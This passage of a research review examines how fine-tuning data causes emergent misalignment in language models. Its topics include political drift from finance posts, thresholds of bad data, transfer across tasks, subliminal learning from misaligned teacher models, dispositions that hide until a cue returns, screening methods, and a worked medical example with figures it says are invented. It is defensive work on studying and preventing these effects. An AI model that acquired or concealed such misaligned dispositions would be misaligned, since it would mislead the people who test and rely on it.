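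They tested the idea on text written by people, starting with an open collection of 250,000 Reddit documents about finance. They narrowed it to 16,358 documents and had GPT-4o classify the political lean of each. Their training set of 3,407 documents combined all 2,385 right-leaning ones with 1,022 neutral ones, so 70% leaned right. After fine-tuning Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on this set, they tested the model on political subjects unrelated to finance, such as healthcare, immigration and gun control.

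| Model | Probability of a right-leaning answer | Substance of financial advice (0 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.336 | 1.69 |
| Ordinary fine-tune | 0.473 | 0.77 |
| Fine-tune with GRASP | 0.397 | 0.99 |

GRASP, the paper's gradient projection method, prevented about 55% of the political drift. More surprisingly, ordinary fine-tuning on financial posts cut the score for financial advice by more than half (last column), and GRASP recovered only a little of the loss. A team that chose this data to improve a model's financial advice would have made the advice worse and given the model a political slant.

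The researchers partly caused the skew, since right-leaning documents made up only 15% of the filtered collection. The comparison also lacks a model fine-tuned on neutral posts alone, so it is hard to say how much of the drift comes from right-leaning authors and how much from imitating Reddit. Terry's two sports models also illustrate this problem.

The advice is to record where each answer came from, and to draw the answers on each subject from several kinds of author so that no single character fits the whole dataset. This advice has only indirect support, because it follows from the causal account and Gilligan-Lee and colleagues did not rebalance the Reddit data to see whether the drift disappeared.

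### Why there is no safe share of bad data

The share of bad answers a dataset can contain before the model's general behaviour suffers seems to depend on the kind of data. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples with different proportions of good and bad answers. Mild misalignment appeared at 25% bad answers for subtly wrong health advice, but only at 75% for insecure code. They warn that these figures are not a lower bound, because earlier data-poisoning studies changed models' behaviour with much smaller shares.

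Their measurements inside the model support the warning. The toxic persona feature became substantially more active when only 5% of the data was bad, even though the misalignment score was still zero. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) also studied GPT-4o and found that both technical performance and safety fell sharply with 10% incorrect data. Dubiński and colleagues added a coding cue to the questions and showed that standard tests can also miss what a model has learned from a data mixture. On average, misalignment under the cue rose with the share of insecure code. But on some questions it peaked at an intermediate share, so testing a few proportions and interpolating could miss the worst case.

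The number of bad examples seems to matter less than whether good examples are mixed in with them. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 pieces of wrong career advice, and about 45% of its answers to general questions were misaligned. Fine-tuning on a random 5% of that data alone (295 examples) produced a slightly higher rate. OpenAI's mixtures with 5% bad data contained about as many bad examples (300) but produced no visible misalignment. The obvious explanation is the 5,700 good examples in OpenAI's mixtures, although the models and judges also differed. Given the result with the coding cue, the good examples may have only hidden the disposition rather than prevented it.

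Removing only the worst of the bad data did little. Paulo and colleagues estimated each example's influence by comparing the gradient it produces with the gradient that makes misaligned answers more likely. They then removed a fifth of the data and retrained:

| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| A random 20% | about 45% |
| The most influential 20% | about 40% |
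| The least influential 20% | almost 55% |

The ranking is informative, since the choice of which fifth to remove changed the rate by almost 15 points. But it is a poor remedy, and a ranking from one model works less well for another because the most influential examples differ between models. The evidence better supports correcting or removing all the bad answers one can find.

There is strong evidence that a little good data improves a misaligned model's ordinary behaviour, but much weaker evidence that it removes the disposition to misbehave. Wang and colleagues took GPT-4o after it had become misaligned through training on insecure code and trained it on about 120 examples of secure code, which reduced its misalignment score to 0.1%. Training on good health advice instead reduced the score to 0.5%. On a broader set of tests, though, some misbehaviours had not returned to their original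 level after further training. The model repaired with health advice also wrote more insecure code than the one repaired with secure code, which suggests that good data on another subject suppresses the broader misalignment without undoing what the model learned from the insecure code. These tests did not include the coding cues that later brought misalignment back in other models.

### Spreading bad data over subjects and tasks

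The persona view predicts that a fixed amount of bad data will do more harm if it is spread over several subjects than if it is confined to one. This is because someone who gives bad advice on medicine, money and sport is more likely to be a bad adviser in general than someone who gives bad advice only on medicine.

Nadaf tested this by holding the bad data at 230,447 tokens and varying the number of domains from one to four. He measured transfer, the rise in the log-probability of misaligned answers to unrelated questions. Four domains together produced a rise of 128.2 nats. Training four separate adapters and adding them together produced 115.6 nats, and a benign mixture of the same size and variety produced 115.2. Spreading the bad data across domains therefore added about 13 nats of transfer beyond either comparison.

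That effect is small, well below the size Nadaf had decided in advance would matter. It also depends on the measure. When he subtracted the rise in the log-probability of aligned answers, the four-domain mixture scored 9.2 nats below the sum of the adapters, though still 6.3 nats above the benign mixture. The judged answers were also inconclusive. The four-domain model gave 26.9% misaligned answers and the single-domain models averaged 15.4%, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.15), and a mixture of just code and finance reached 41.0%. These results give no reason to think that spreading bad data across domains dilutes its effect, and only weak reason to think it makes things worse.

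The task in the training data affects how misalignment spreads more than the subject does. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, built twelve misaligned datasets by crossing three subjects (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, critique and summarizing). They fine-tuned a model on each dataset and tested it on all twelve combinations. Misalignment carried over more strongly to the same task in another subject than to another task in the same subject. It also carried over strongly between advice and tutoring, possibly because both involve telling the user what to do.

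The same pattern appeared in an artificial language where the researchers could vary the similarity of subjects and tasks independently. The main results held in models from three families, so this is among the better-supported findings on where to test first. After training on medical advice, a team should test financial advice before medical summaries.

An open question about a risky investment also leaves much more room for a harmful answer than a request to summarize a passage about mathematics. A judge that saw only the prompts could partly predict which ones would get misaligned answers. A test set full of closed questions would therefore make almost any fine-tuned model look safe.

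### Who wrote the answers

Most datasets known to cause emergent misalignment came from language models. Vetter and colleagues asked in 2026 whether ordinary human writing could do the same. They took 23 features that caused misalignment when steered and searched a million web documents for the ones that activated each feature most strongly. The matches included stories about villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and sarcastic or cynical commentary. The models' pre-training data is secret, so these documents show what kind of text the features respond to, but not where the models learned them.

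The researchers then selected the best-matching documents for three of the features and had a language model write a suitable request for each one. They trained on two versions of this data. In one, the answer was the human text with web clutter removed. In the other, GPT-4o mini wrote a new question and answer, using the document only as inspiration.

The human text never produced clear misalignment. Its highest misalignment rate was 4.6%, in a model that also gave incoherent answers 32% of the time. The generated question-and-answer pairs produced rates of up to 10.8%, with 5% incoherent answers, and they produced misalignment even when the documents came from a feature of a different model. Pairs generated from random documents had a smaller effect, 4.0% compared with 10.4% in the clearest case, so the content matters as well as the form. The experiment doesn't show whether the effect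 of form comes from the question-and-answer format or from a language model's phrasing. Training on the same content written by people as direct answers to questions would separate the two.

Human data isn't safe by default, though. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o became mildly incoherent and misaligned after 5 to 10 steps of training on benign human datasets, and the forum answers on chemistry had a similar effect. Raw text that has little effect can have a clear one once it is converted into chat examples, so extra care with that conversion is a reasonable precaution.

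Generated data carries a further risk that reading it does not reveal. In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a trait from a teacher model through data with no apparent connection to the trait. In the best-known example, a student trained on number sequences from a teacher that preferred owls came to prefer owls too. Askin and colleagues made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct misaligned, used it as a teacher on harmless prompts, and trained copies of the original model as students. In ordinary fine-tuning, the student was trained on the teacher's answers after a filter removed any that looked misaligned or incoherent. In on-policy distillation, the student wrote its own answers and the teacher only scored how likely each word was.

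| Training method | Misaligned answers after varied everyday prompts | Misaligned answers after mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating the teacher's answers | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| On-policy distillation | 67.2% | 24.5% |

The teachers averaged 83.3% and the original model 6.7%. In another model, the researchers had one teacher supervise answers that a different misaligned model had written. The student's pattern of misbehaviour depended on the supervising teacher and hardly at all on the source of the answers. The data mainly determined how much misalignment transferred to the student.

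A team that uses generated data should run misalignment tests on the model that generated or scored it (the teacher), because filtering the text is not enough. The evidence for this is strong when teacher and student start from the same model, as all the pairs tested did. It supports few conclusions about a teacher from an unrelated model family.

### Screening a dataset before training

The paper that introduced persona vectors also proposed using them to screen data. As Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, describe the method, each training example gets the score

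v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]

Here x is the question, y the training answer, y′ the answer the original model would give, a the activation at some layer, and v the trait direction. Suppose v represents recklessness. If the training answer has a projection of 7 onto v and the model's own answer has a projection of 2, the score is 5, and training on this example would pull the model towards recklessness. For a question about skydiving, both answers might have a projection of 6. The score is then 0, because the training answer is no more reckless than the model's own.

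A faster version skips y′ and uses only v · a(x, y), so it would give the harmless skydiving answer a high score. When Kowal and colleagues timed these methods on 1,000 examples, the faster version took 57 seconds, the full score took 142, and a gradient-based method took about 1,170.

The scores were tested by removing the highest-scoring examples from datasets that were half bad and half benign, then retraining. Projection worked well for medical advice and odd opinions, which resemble the questions used to test for an evil trait. It did much worse for mistakes in school mathematics, where the version that needs less computation sometimes failed to find the harmful examples at all. On OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by people, a model trained on the 5% of examples that looked safest followed instructions as well as one trained on all of them. Its "evil" score was 0.8,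 compared with 2.3 for the model trained on everything. Both scores are low on a scale from 0 to 100, so the filter had little harm to remove.

False answers with no harmful content are a larger blind spot in checking training data. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports, sorted by how wrong they were. When the training data was mathematics, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% with the mildest errors to over 60% with the worst. In all four subjects, the more confidently the original model preferred the true answer, the more misaligned it became after fine-tuning.

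They then taught the model one false fact at a time, for 12 facts, with two kinds of data. To generate the first kind, they told a model to assert the false fact and never admit that it was false. For the second, they told the model that the fact was true and described a world in which it was. They deleted these instructions before training. The first kind caused more misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts, and no screening method could tell which kind was worse:

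- The safety classifier Llama Guard flagged at most 2.2% of any false-fact dataset, and a GPT-4o judge at most 1.2%. Both flagged at least 76% of openly harmful medical and financial advice.
- Projection onto eight trait directions gave higher scores for false data than for matched true data, especially for hallucination, but about the same scores for both kinds of false data.

Projection apparently detected that the data was false, but not how much harm training on it would do. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues think the harm comes from training a model to assert what it still represents as false. After fine-tuning on the first kind of data, the more strongly a model's activations still favoured the true fact, the more misaligned it was (a correlation of 0.96). But this is a correlation across 12 facts, and the two kinds of data also differ in wording. OpenAI's results also don't fully fit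 this explanation, since subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. Part of that difference may come from the scoring, which counted absurd answers as incoherent.

A language model can also read a dataset and predict what training on it will do. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of over 5,000 such predictions, covering 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of failure. When asked directly, leading models scored between 0.48 and 0.65, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. A system that combined an AI auditor with a simple statistical model reached 0.80. The auditor rated how consistently and how broadly a dataset pushed towards misbehaviour, and the statistical model adjusted the rating for how common each failure was. Removing the examples this system flagged from UltraChat, a large chat dataset, usually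 improved results on multiple-choice tests, but the benefit in open conversations was unclear.

Screening is therefore useful for deciding which data to examine first. A clean result is weak evidence that a dataset is safe.

### A worked example with 6,000 medical answers

Suppose a team has 6,000 answers to medical questions and knows that some are wrong. Clinicians can check only 1,500, chosen at random, and they find that 120 (8%) are wrong. The whole dataset then probably contains between 400 and 560 wrong answers.

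The team should first check where the errors come from. If most come from one contributor who sells supplements, they suggest a particular kind of author as well as sharing a subject, and the simplest remedy is to remove everything by that contributor. Errors scattered across many contributors imply less about any author. The team can also test whether the original model picks each wrong answer or its correction. Errors for which it confidently picks the correction are more worrying, if the results on false facts carry over to medicine. Correct answers that the model rejects are also worth checking, because it may rate a new treatment guideline as false, just as it would a real error. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues raise this possibility but did not test it with true updates.

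**Matched versions.** The 1,500 checked answers are enough to make three small datasets:

| Version | Answers | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Original | As collected | As collected |
| Corrected | The 120 errors replaced with correct answers of similar length and style | As collected |
| Framed | As collected | For the 120 errors, the request asks for a typical mistake that students should find |

The difference between the original and corrected versions measures the effect of the errors, and the difference between the original and framed versions measures how much of that effect depends on what the errors imply about their author. Framing also changes the requests, so a fourth version with an irrelevant sentence of the same length would be a useful control. The framed version is for diagnosis only, because this kind of inoculation can leave a disposition that returns when the framing returns.

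The pilot fine-tune should use the same model, chat format and training method as the final product. The effects of the same data can spread very differently with an adapter than with full fine-tuning, as Drake and Eberstadt found for insecure code, so a pilot with the wrong method could overstate or understate the spread. Their adapter model also gave 4.8% misaligned answers when trained and tested with a plain template, but 2.1% with the model's usual chat format. Each version needs at least three training runs. The team should also train on all 6,000 answers as collected, because a clean result from a quarter of the data doesn't show that the rest is safe.

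**In-domain and unrelated tests.** Clinicians, or a judge with checked reference answers, should measure the in-domain rate by counting medical errors on new questions. They should not use an alignment score, which would mix skill with disposition. The unrelated questions should include the standard ones and requests for advice on money, sport and work, because misalignment tends to appear in answers to requests that resemble the training task. The team needs about 770 independent answers per version for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 3%, and more if it repeats questions.

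The team should run the same conversations through the original-data and corrected-data fine-tunes and compare their activations along several trait directions. OpenAI's results suggest that, with 8% errors, a persona feature might rise before any behaviour changes. A rise could also reflect falsehood alone rather than a persona change, so it is worth also testing whether the fine-tuned model gives wrong advice in its own words but still picks the correct answer in a multiple-choice test. That inconsistency accompanied misalignment in the false-fact experiments. Neither check is reliable enough to justify approving a dataset.

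**Contexts like the training data.** Here 92% of the answers are good, and a mixture like that can hide misalignment from standard tests. The team should therefore ask the unrelated questions again with the medical system prompt, in the format of the training answers, and in medical settings, such as a bored patient in a waiting room who wants something to do. The corrected version must get the same prompts. Suppose the results, with 800 answers in each cell of the last two columns, look like this (the figures are invented):

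| Version | Medical errors | Misaligned, unrelated questions | Misaligned, same questions with a medical cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected | 3% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Original | 9% | 0.7% | 5.0% |
| Framed | 4% | 0.5% | 3.0% |

Someone who checked only the third column would have approved the data. The last column shows that the model learned something from the errors that extends well beyond medical facts but appears mainly in medical settings, where people would use the model. The gap between 5.0% and 3.0% is too small to rely on, especially with repeated questions, so the team can't say how much the effect depends on the apparent author.

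The sensible response is to have clinicians check the other 4,500 answers, correct the errors, and run the cue tests again. Corrections might work better if they include reasons, as they did in Anthropic's training on ethical advice, though that was a different subject. If checking everything costs too much, the team could train on only the 1,500 checked answers. The model would learn less medicine, but this is easier to justify than adding good examples until the standard tests stop showing a problem.
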